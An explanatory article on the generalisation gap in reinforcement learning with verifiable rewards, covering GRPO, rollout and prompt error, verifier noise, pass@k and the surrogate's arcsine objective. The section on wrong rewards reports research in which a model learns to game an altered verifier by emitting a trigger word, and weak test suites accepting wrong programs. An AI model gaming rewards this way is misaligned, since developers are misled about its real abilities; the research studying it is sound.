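# The generalisation gap in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: training surrogate and population objective

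## Reinforcement learning from automatically checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the answers that passed more probable and those that failed less probable. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences. RLVR keeps that method's objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function.

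The training problems form a finite list, and developers usually already have the answers. They want a model that does well on problems outside the list, and the average score on the list can overstate its performance on those problems. The generalisation gap is the difference between the score on the training problems and the score on new problems from the same source.

### A problem, a policy and a verifier

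Take the problem "What is 37 × 48?", whose answer is 1776. The text that goes into the model is the prompt. A language model has no single fixed reply to it. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each point it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random. Every complete answer therefore has some probability, which Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, write as a product over tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

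π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy π is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers given a prompt. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from π.

One rollout on the example might read "37 × 50 is 1850, less 74 is 1776". Another might split the product into 30 × 48 = 1440 and 7 × 48 = 326 (should be 336) and reach 1766. A third might miscalculate 37 × 50 as 1860, subtract 84 instead of 74, and still reach 1776.

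The verifier is the program that scores these, and its score is the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes the usual arrangement. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that simple rules can compare it with the known result. For competition programming, the verifier runs the submitted code against prepared test cases. The checks can be fairly crude. In the experiments in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), the verifier searches only the last 300 characters of the response for an answer, and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, the first and third rollouts above both earn 1, although the third contains bad arithmetic, because the verifier gives no extra credit for good reasoning.

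Some verifiers do not need a stored answer. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with checking code. One of its tasks asks for the path with the smallest total across a grid of numbers, and the code computes the optimum and compares the model's answer with it. The paper also gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid is hard but checking a completed one is easy.

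The pass rate, p, is the probability that a rollout on a given prompt passes the verifier. It depends on both the prompt and the policy. For example, before training, a model might have a pass rate of 0.25 on 37 × 48 and near 1 on 12 × 11.

### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Suk and Duan describe as a standard choice for RLVR. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. One training step goes like this:

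1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Sample a group of G rollouts for each prompt from the current policy.
3. Run the verifier on every rollout, which gives rewards r₁, …, r_G for each group.
4. Turn each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
5. Adjust the model's weights so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable, with more force the larger the advantage.

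The momentum experiments use 16 prompts per batch and G = 8, so each update rests on 128 rollouts.

Say that 37 × 48 is in the batch and two of its eight rollouts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two passing rollouts lie 0.75 above it and the six failing ones 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failing one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Within the group the advantages add up to zero. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance gets 1.62 and −0.54.)

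The same sum for other outcomes gives very different weights to a success:

| Rollouts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The update strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. When all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes no reward signal to the update. This is common late in training. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) examined a model with 1.5 billion parameters after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of such training and found that only about a quarter of its 136,000 training examples still produced a mixture of passes and failures.

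Step 5 simplifies the real algorithm, GRPO, which follows the gradient of a surrogate objective. This objective is built from the advantages and from likelihood ratios, each of which is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. The weights can differ because sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers use each batch for several updates. For example, the run that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero (the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained purely by reinforcement learning) sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches.

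### Averages, expected values and overfitting

If two of eight rollouts on a prompt pass, the sample average of the 0/1 reward is 0.25, but the true pass rate may be different. The pass rate is the reward's expected value, which the sample average approaches as the number of rollouts grows without limit. If the true pass rate is 0.25 and the rollouts are independent, meaning that none influences another, a group of eight contains exactly two passes about 31% of the time and no passes about 10% of the time. The typical distance between the average of n rollouts and the pass rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 0.15 for eight rollouts and 0.015 for eight hundred.

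Training prompts are also random draws. Suppose a generator picks two whole numbers between 10 and 99 at random and asks for their product, which gives 8,100 possible prompts. A training set might be a thousand independent draws from this generator, but a developer cares about the expected reward over the whole generator, which here is the pass rate averaged over all 8,100 prompts. Real sources of problems are much harder to describe, but the theory models them in the same way. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) treats the m training prompts as independent draws from a source distribution and bounds the expected reward on that distribution.

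In ordinary supervised learning, the training set pairs inputs with correct outputs, and training adjusts the model until it reproduces those outputs. A flexible enough model can do this by memorising them. A thousand draws from the multiplication generator give about 941 different prompts. A lookup table containing only the answers to those prompts scores 100% on the training set but about 11.6% on fresh draws, which is the chance that a fresh draw is in the table. A model that had learned long multiplication would score 100% on both.

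The training score cannot distinguish improvement that carries over to new problems from overfitting, which is improvement that comes from the particular contents of the training set and does not carry over. The standard way to detect overfitting is to score the model on a held-out set of problems from the same source that had no influence on training. The momentum experiments use a held-out set of 1,000 problems, chosen at random from the dataset before training.

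### When the model writes its own training data

RLVR differs from supervised learning in what the training set contains. According to *SynthRL* (2025), RLVR needs inputs and correct final outputs, but no annotated reasoning steps. With verifiers like those of He and colleagues, even the correct outputs are unnecessary. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning and started reinforcement learning directly from a base model, so the model had no worked solutions to imitate. In the 1776 example, the answer is stored in the verifier, and information about it reaches the weights only through scores. These scores carry little information, since each is a single pass or fail for a whole rollout, which in DeepSeek's run could be tens of thousands of tokens long. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in that field, contrasts this weak but scalable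 feedback with the richer labels of supervised fine-tuning, and lists as an open question when pass/fail rewards are statistically sufficient.

A model can memorise answers even when it is given none to copy. If a rollout's reasoning is nonsense but it ends on 1776, the correct answer to 37 × 48, GRPO makes the whole rollout more likely, and enough repetitions can teach the policy to print 1776 whenever 37 × 48 appears. The policy must first reach the answer by chance, though. If it never succeeds on a prompt, all eight rollouts in each group fail and the prompt provides no training signal.

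The training data also change as the policy changes. A supervised dataset stays fixed across passes, whereas RLVR samples rollouts from the current policy or one close to it. If the pass rate on 37 × 48 rises from 0.25 to 0.95, all eight rollouts will pass about two times in three, and the prompt then drops out of the update. Which prompts contribute to training therefore depends on the policy's progress so far.

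In RLVR, the reward for a fixed model and prompt varies between attempts because the model samples its answer, whereas in the supervised case that Zhu and colleagues use for comparison, a fixed model and training example give a single loss. Using finitely many rollouts per prompt therefore adds a second error to the one from having finitely many prompts.

The first kind of shortage is easy to fix with more computing time, because a policy can generate any number of answers to the same question. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek gives its length as 1.6 passes through the training set, which implies roughly 208,000 questions. Another five million answers to those questions would give very precise estimates of their pass rates but would not add any new questions.

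### How many prompts there are

Training sets vary widely in size. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 open mathematical datasets with between 17,000 and 481,000 problems each, and traces 1.45 million instances across these datasets and the collections behind them. Lu and colleagues made over 700,000 more tasks in mathematics, programming and science by removing a reasoning step from existing text and asking the model to pick the missing step from a list of options. The training sets in *Beyond Variance* (2026) include one with 1,209 prompts and another with only two.

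The large counts somewhat overstate the variety of the data. Huang and colleagues found that most of the datasets are variants of a few shared upstream collections, and they traced over 99.7% of the instances to 20 original sources. They also found 36,148 training instances that match problems in common mathematics benchmarks, some differing only in formatting. A benchmark problem that was in the training set is not a new prompt, even if it is labelled as test data, and a good score on it may reflect memorised answers.

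When the training set is tiny, two models can each come close to their highest training reward yet improve by very different amounts on other problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on as few as eight mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with extra mathematical pre-training, took 302 updates to come within 1% of its highest training reward. By then it had gained 29.7 percentage points on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, reached the same point in 55 updates and had gained 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation in Llama. The comparison is loose, because MATH-500 and the eight training problems come from different collections and the two models started from different levels.

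## Expected reward, training reward and the gap between them

A cleaner comparison than MATH-500 against eight training problems would hold the policy and reward fixed and change only the prompts. This requires three averages of the same reward.

### Three averages

Write D for the source distribution of prompts and r(x, y) for the verifier's reward on answer y to prompt x, a number between 0 and 1. The pass rate p(x) is then the expected value of r(x, y) over rollouts y from the policy π. The population objective averages the pass rate over the whole source:

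J(π) = E_{x∼D} [ p(x) ]

The training set consists of m independent draws x₁, …, x_m from D. Averaging the pass rate over those prompts alone gives

Ĵ_m(π) = (1/m) · Σᵢ p(xᵢ)

To estimate this, a developer can sample n new rollouts yᵢ₁, …, yᵢₙ from π on each training prompt and average the rewards:

Ĵ_{m,n}(π) = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ r(xᵢ, yᵢⱼ)

Computing Ĵ_m exactly would take unlimited rollouts, and computing J would usually take unlimited prompts as well.

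The reward curve from a training run differs slightly from Ĵ_{m,n}. Each point comes from one batch of prompts and the policy at that step, so the curve combines small samples from hundreds of policies. To get Ĵ_{m,n} for the finished policy, a developer has to run that policy on the training prompts again. Zhu and colleagues did this with 64 rollouts on each of 4,096 training prompts. They subsampled these prompts from much larger training sets, which adds a small error.

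The reward in these formulas also need not be the one used in training, as long as it is the same on both sides of the comparison. For database queries, Zhu and colleagues trained with a reward of 1 for a correct result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed query, but stated their main guarantee for plain accuracy.

### Rollout error and prompt error

The generalisation gap is Ĵ_{m,n} − J. Subtracting Ĵ_m and adding it back splits the gap in two:

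Ĵ_{m,n} − J = (Ĵ_{m,n} − Ĵ_m) + (Ĵ_m − J)

The first bracket is the rollout error, due to finite n, and the second is the prompt error, due to finite m. Zhu and colleagues call them intrinsic and extrinsic error and write them with the opposite sign. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses the same split for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

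For example, a policy with pass rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 on a training set of four prompts has a Ĵ_m of 0.5. If 12 of its 20 rollouts (five per prompt) pass, Ĵ_{m,n} is 0.6. If its pass rate over the whole source is 0.42, the gap is 0.18, of which 0.10 is rollout error (0.6 − 0.5) and 0.08 is prompt error (0.5 − 0.42). With different sampled prompts or rollouts, the two errors could have had opposite signs and partly cancelled.

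The split is plain algebra and holds for any policy, wherever it came from. The two errors behave differently, though. As long as the rollouts are new, the rollout error averages out to zero, even for a policy that has memorised every training answer, and it shrinks as n grows. The prompt error averages out to zero only if the policy does not depend on which prompts happened to be in the training set. A trained policy does depend on them. And since n appears nowhere in Ĵ_m − J, no amount of extra sampling reduces the prompt error, a point that Tang and colleagues also make. (How large each error can plausibly get is a matter for the concentration inequalities further on.)

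### Why the surrogate is not in the sum

The surrogate objective L, which GRPO optimises, appears in neither bracket. The value of L is not an amount of reward, so a third term, L − Ĵ_{m,n}, would have no useful meaning.

Before the first update on a batch, every likelihood ratio equals 1, so a group's contribution to L is the average of its advantages (leaving aside any penalty term). That average is always zero, however many of the eight rollouts pass, so L starts every batch at 0 whether the policy solves 1% of problems or 99%.

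OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, warns that the training loss of the simplest such algorithm has the same gradient as performance only at the current weights, on data from the current policy. After one step, the loss no longer tracks performance, and lowering it further on the same batch can make the policy much worse. Researchers sometimes call this overfitting to the batch, but OpenAI notes that the phrase does not refer to generalisation error.

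An experiment with DAPO shows how the value of L can mislead. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a variant of GRPO with "dynamic sampling", which discards every group whose rollouts all pass or all fail and draws more prompts until the batch is full. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compared training with and without this step, at eight rollouts per prompt. Dynamic sampling gave a higher surrogate value but no gain in accuracy. Part of the difference in surrogate value may arise because the discarded groups have zero advantages and would have pulled the average towards zero.

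Dynamic sampling also changes which prompts the surrogate averages over. For a prompt with pass rate p, a group of eight is kept with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.99 when p is 0.5 but 0.08 when p is 0.01. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the method for tilting training towards problems of medium difficulty. This also affects reward curves if the software averages over only the groups that are kept. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05, those groups have an average reward of about 0.15.

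We can still compare L with J in two ways. We can ask whether a small gradient step that raises L also raises J, and how far the J of the policy that maximises L falls below the best available J. The difference that remains with unlimited prompts and rollouts is the surrogate bias, which the next section covers.

### A policy that memorises

Suppose the source consists of 10,000 equally likely problems and a base model has a pass rate of 0.4 on each. Training on 100 of them teaches the model those 100 answers by heart and changes nothing else. Its pass rate is now 1 on the training problems and still 0.4 on the other 9,900, so

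Ĵ_m = 1 and J = (100 × 1 + 9,900 × 0.4) / 10,000 = 0.406

The gap is 0.594, and all of it is prompt error. Every rollout on a training problem passes, so Ĵ_{m,n} is exactly 1 whether n is 1 or 1,000. Repeated runs on those 100 problems would all score 1, so repeating them would not reveal the gap. Testing on 100 new problems from the same source would reveal it, with an expected score of about 41%.

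The model's training reward rose by 0.6 and its population reward by 0.006, so 1% of the improvement carried over, equal to the share of the source it memorised. If it had memorised 5,000 problems, J would be 0.7 and the gap 0.3. If it had memorised all 10,000, there would be no gap, because the training set would be the entire source and a lookup table would solve every problem in it.

### The best of twenty

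A gap can also appear without memorisation. Suppose there are 20 deterministic policies, each right on exactly half of the source, and one policy's mistakes carry no information about another's. A developer scores all 20 on the same 100 problems and keeps the best.

Each score is an average of 100 independent results that are 0 or 1 with equal chance, so it has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. For any policy named in advance, the expected gap is zero. The highest of 20 such scores, however, lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner at

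0.5 + 1.87 × 0.05 ≈ 0.59

The chance that at least one of the 20 scores 60 or more is about 44%. The highest scorer's J is still 0.5, and the expected gap of 0.09 comes entirely from choosing by score.

This is prompt error again. The winner gives the same answers each time, so rescoring it on the same problems produces the same score. If the policies instead answered at random, with a pass rate of 0.5 on every problem, their scores would spread out just as much, but because of rollout error. A second run of the winner on the same 100 problems would then score about 0.5.

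The excess grows slowly with the number of policies. With 200 policies, the winner's expected score is about 0.64. Adding problems shrinks the excess, and with 20 policies and 10,000 problems the winner's expected score would be 0.51.

Developers often make this kind of choice. Zhu and colleagues, for example, trained with three learning rates and kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward. Checkpoints from similar runs have much in common, so the excess should be smaller than for the same number of unrelated policies. But training itself uses the training rewards to search an enormous number of possible policies, so a guarantee for one fixed policy does not cover the policy that training produces.

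### When the reward is wrong

J is the expected value of the verifier's reward. Let r* be the reward that a perfect judge of correctness would give, and let J* be its expected value under the same policy and source. The verifier error is J − J*. Both terms of the generalisation gap use the verifier's reward, so the gap can be zero however wrong the verifier is.

In the simplest model, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with a fixed probability ρ₀ (the false-positive rate) and rejects a right one with a fixed probability ρ₁ (the false-negative rate). Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the expected reward is then a straight-line function of the true one. Averaged over prompts and rollouts, their result reads

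J = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · J*

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. For a policy that answers correctly 60% of the time, the formula gives 0.54 under the rule-based checker and 0.64 under the language model.

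The same formula applies on the training prompts, so noise of this kind multiplies the prompt error by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. For the language-model verifier this factor is 0.50, so the memorising policy's gap of 0.594 would be measured as about 0.30. A noisy verifier can therefore make overfitting look milder than it is.

As long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, a policy with a higher J* also has a higher J, which helps explain why training often works despite random verifier errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) deliberately flipped unit-test rewards and reported a peak test reward of 0.892 with both error rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%, using a single random seed. Tolerance varies between models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed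 at 30%.

Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, and a policy can learn to produce that kind of answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a verifier altered to accept any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Its final true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an unaltered verifier.

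In this experiment the verifier error was very large, but the expected generalisation gap was zero. Egashira and colleagues went through the training problems only once, so each batch was new to the policy that answered it, and the batch's mean reward was an unbiased estimate of J. Testing on a held-out set with the same verifier would not have revealed the error either, because the trick works just as well on new sums.

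Verifier error can also look like a generalisation gap. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks. One was rewarded using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate set of about a hundred tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks, where both were scored with the larger set. Anyone who subtracted the strict held-out score from the lenient training score would count those eight points as overfitting, although they come from using two different rewards. Even the larger test set is not r*. Zhang audited the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and judged about 48% of them to be wrong.

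Some papers use the term more broadly. Tang and colleagues define generalisation error as the distance between the measured objective and the true one, which includes reward error. The narrower definition used here separates reward error from the error caused by training on a limited set of prompts, because adding prompts does not fix a faulty verifier.

### When the prompts change

J is defined for one particular source of prompts. If users bring problems from another distribution Q, the relevant quantity is J_Q, the expected reward over Q. The effect of changing the distribution is J_Q − J, again for the same policy and verifier.

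A policy that has properly learned two-digit multiplication has J = 1 and a generalisation gap of zero. If it gets only three in ten five-digit products right, J_Q − J is −0.7. Nothing in the two-digit data, training or held-out, would reveal this difference. The guarantees that Zhu and colleagues derive from training prompts therefore hold only for problems from the training distribution. A guarantee for any other distribution requires a sample of problems from it and a verifier that works on them.

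Scores on public benchmarks often mix the generalisation gap with the effect of a change of distribution. In the comparison of Qwen and Llama on MATH-500, for example, the difference between training reward and test score includes both. Separating them requires a held-out set from the training collection.

### When repeated attempts stop helping

J measures the chance of success in one attempt. Many uses allow several attempts, for example when a program can test eight candidate solutions and keep one that works. The usual measure is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts passes, which is the average of 1 − (1 − p(x))^k over prompts. For a 0/1 reward, J equals pass@1.

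Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model has a pass rate of 0.4 on every problem, so its pass@8 is 1 − 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.98. After training, it always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest, and these proportions are the same for training prompts and new ones. J rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the generalisation gap is zero, but pass@8 falls from 0.98 to 0.6 because the eight attempts at a problem now either all succeed or all fail. Loss of diversity here means a fall in pass@k relative to pass@1.

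Cai and colleagues report a milder version. They estimate pass@8 from 16 attempts per problem, as the share of all possible sets of eight attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. In one of their experiments with noisy rewards, training raised a small Qwen model's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 47.5% to 67.7%, but its pass@8 only from 62.8% to 67.9%, so eight attempts were hardly better than one after training. More generally, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the advantage of trained models over their base models often shrinks when both get the same number of attempts. They also cite work in which longer training or differently shaped rewards widened the range of problems a model could solve.

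### From a rising reward to a better model

Inferring from a rise in training reward that the model is better at the task involves several steps, and each of the errors above undermines a different step.

1. *The average reward in the training log rose.* This has to be an average of rewards. A rising surrogate value does not establish it, and an average over the groups that survive dynamic sampling is a poor substitute.
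2. *So the policy's pass rates on the training prompts rose.* Rollout error attacks this step. One batch of 128 rollouts can beat another by luck, or because it happened to contain easier prompts.
3. *So its pass rate over the whole source rose.* Prompt error attacks this step, whether it comes from memorising or from choosing the best of many candidates. For the memorising policy the conclusion is true in direction and wrong in size by a factor of 100.
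4. *So it gives more correct answers to problems from that source.* Verifier error attacks this step, as in the runs that rewarded the word "python".
5. *So it gives more correct answers to the problems that users will bring.* A change of prompt distribution attacks this step.
6. *So it is better at the task.* Loss of diversity attacks this step if the task allows several attempts.

A held-out set that shares the training set's source and verifier tests step 3 but not steps 4 to 6. Testing step 4 requires a better verifier or a human audit of accepted answers, and testing step 5 requires problems from the new distribution.

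Step 6 has another weakness when a task allows the answer "I don't know". A verifier that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else gives a refusal the same reward as a confident mistake, so a policy loses nothing by guessing. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but its accuracy was modest on those that only it attempted. Whether R1 is the better model depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which a 0/1 reward does not measure.

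## How the surrogate differs from expected reward with unlimited data

With unlimited prompts and rollouts, Ĵ_{m,n} would equal J and the generalisation gap would vanish. GRPO would still not maximise J, because it follows the gradient of a surrogate. The surrogate is derived from J through several changes, and only the first, importance weighting, is exact.

### Importance weighting

J averages over rollouts from π, the policy in training. The rollouts in a batch come from μ, the policy that sampled them, and the two differ as soon as the weights move. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each answer in proportion to how much more probable it is under π. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, start from this form of the objective:

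J(π) = E_{x∼D, y∼μ} [ (π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) · r(x, y) ]

An answer with probability 0.02 under μ and 0.03 under π gets a weight of 1.5. The equation holds for every π, provided that every answer π can produce has nonzero probability under μ.

The weights are difficult to use because they vary so widely. An answer's likelihood ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so if each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable under π, the answer's weight is about 21,000, and if each is 1% less probable, it is about 0.00004. A few answers would dominate any average, and Zheng and colleagues consider the resulting gradient usually unworkable.

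### From a product to a sum

Write w_t for the likelihood ratio of the t-th token. When every w_t is close to 1, the product of the ratios is close to 1 plus the sum of the deviations (w_t − 1). Substituting the sum gives the per-token surrogate:

J(π) ≈ J(μ) + E_{x∼D, y∼μ} [ r(x, y) · Σ_t (w_t − 1) ]

This step drops every product of two or more deviations. A 1,000-token answer contains 499,500 pairs of tokens, so the error can become large even if each token's probability barely changes. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the error exactly. Each token's term should also be multiplied by the likelihood ratio of all the tokens after it, but the surrogate sets that factor to 1. The surrogate therefore evaluates a change to one token as if the old policy wrote the rest of the answer.

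Suppose, for example, that answers have two tokens, the verifier accepts only "A A", and μ picks A with probability 0.5 each time. Then J(μ) is 0.25, and three possible new policies compare as follows:

| Probability of A under π (first token, second token) | Change in J | Change in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| 1.0, 0.1 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

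For a small change, the surrogate is close to the expected reward. In the last row, the surrogate rises while the expected reward falls, because the surrogate's formula values the better first token as if the second still had a 50% chance of being right.

When π = μ, every ratio is 1 and both sides of the approximation equal J(μ). Their gradients are also equal there, as *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Neither the values nor the gradients are guaranteed to agree for any other π. (Implementations often omit constants such as J(μ), which changes the surrogate's value but not its gradient.) *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error in terms of how far π has moved from μ, and finds that a bound based on the average divergence per token is the tighter one for long answers.

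The surrogate has this error but far less variance. If the token ratios are independent, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05, then over 10,000 tokens their product has a standard deviation of about 264,000, compared with 5 for their sum.

### Clipping

Since the approximation holds only near μ, GRPO removes the incentive to move far away. It inherits the method from proximal policy optimisation. For a token with ratio w in an answer with advantage A, the surrogate uses

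min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. A typical ε is 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the term rises with w up to 1.2 and is flat beyond. If the advantage is negative, the term stops improving once w falls below 0.8. A token whose ratio has moved the wrong way keeps its full gradient, so the update can still bring it back.

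Clipping discards whatever the token would have contributed outside the range. It changes nothing when the policy equals μ, since every ratio is 1. It affects rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, whereas a token with probability 0.9 can never reach it, because raising its probability to 1 gives a ratio of only 1.11. Once a token's term is flat, it contributes no gradient, but the token's ratio can still move further out of range because updates for other tokens change the weights they share.

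### Why the surrogate's value is always zero on-policy

The surrogate starts each batch at 0, as we saw, and unlimited rollouts do not change this. On a prompt with pass rate p strictly between 0 and 1, the mean reward is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the expected advantage under the sampling policy is

E_{y∼π} [ (r − p) / √(p(1 − p)) ] = (p − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = 0

If we replace μ with π everywhere in the surrogate, we therefore get a function that is 0 for every policy, so its gradient is also 0. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) uses this to distinguish that function from the one whose gradient GRPO computes. GRPO holds the sampling policy and the advantages fixed and differentiates only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The resulting gradient is not zero, so it must be the gradient of some other function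 of the policy.

### The arcsine objective

To find that function, take one prompt, one update per batch and a very large group, and leave out clipping and any penalty term. The gradient that GRPO follows is then

g = E_{y∼π} [ ((r − p) / √(p(1 − p))) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

Two facts simplify it. Multiplying π(y | x) by ∇log π(y | x) gives ∇π(y | x). Summed over the accepted answers, this is the gradient of the pass rate, so E[r·∇log π] = ∇p. Summed over all answers, it is the gradient of a total that always equals 1, so E[∇log π] = 0. The −p in the numerator therefore has no effect on the expected gradient, and

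g = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[ 2·arcsin(√p) ]

The last step holds because the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the expected value of 2·arcsin(√(p(x))) over prompts, while J is the expected value of p(x). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) independently derives the same result.

The difference comes entirely from dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean alone would give ∇p, the true gradient. The division multiplies a prompt's gradient by 2 when p is 0.5, by 3.3 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and by 10 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The arcsine curve appears because these multipliers are fixed within a batch but recomputed for each new one.

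The original GRPO also divides each answer's terms by the answer's length, which the derivation above leaves out. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a wrong answer of 100 tokens. This difference between the surrogate and J also remains with unlimited data.

### A reversal on two prompts

Suppose the source has two equally likely prompts and two policies are available. The first has a pass rate of 0.7 on both prompts. The second always solves one prompt and solves the other 36% of the time. Expected reward favours the first:

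J = (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.70 against J = (1.0 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68

On the arcsine objective, a pass rate of 0.7 is worth 1.98, a pass rate of 1 is worth π (the number) or 3.14, and a pass rate of 0.36 is worth 1.29. The averages are

(1.98 + 1.98)/2 = 1.98 against (3.14 + 1.29)/2 = 2.21

so the order is reversed. The arcsine curve is steep near 1, and going from 0.7 to certainty adds 1.16 on one prompt, more than the 0.70 lost on the other.

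Other ways of weighting the update have their own objectives. Davis and Recht show that training on the average of the accepted answers, a form of rejection sampling, approximately maximises log p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − p, so that easy prompts count for less, gives arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). They point out that the developers of Kimi 1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, get much the same effect by sampling hard problems more often. For the two policies above, the averages are:

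| Method | Objective per prompt | Pass rates 0.7, 0.7 | Pass rates 1.0, 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | p | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin(√p) | 1.98 | 2.21 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | −0.36 | −0.51 |
| GRPO multiplied by 1 − p | arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)) | 1.45 | 1.35 |

Only GRPO reverses the ranking of this pair. Subtracting only the mean cannot reverse any ranking, because its objective is J itself, but rejection sampling and GRPO multiplied by 1 − p can reverse the ranking of other pairs. The logarithm penalises low pass rates heavily, so it ranks pass rates of 0.5 and 0.5 above 0.9 and 0.2, although the latter give the higher J (0.55 against 0.50).

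The reversal can occur only when prompts conflict. On a single prompt, the arcsine rises whenever the pass rate rises, so the two objectives rank policies the same way. Davis and Recht note that a policy flexible enough to solve every prompt maximises all four objectives, but that the practical effect of the rescaling is hard to guess when there are several prompts.

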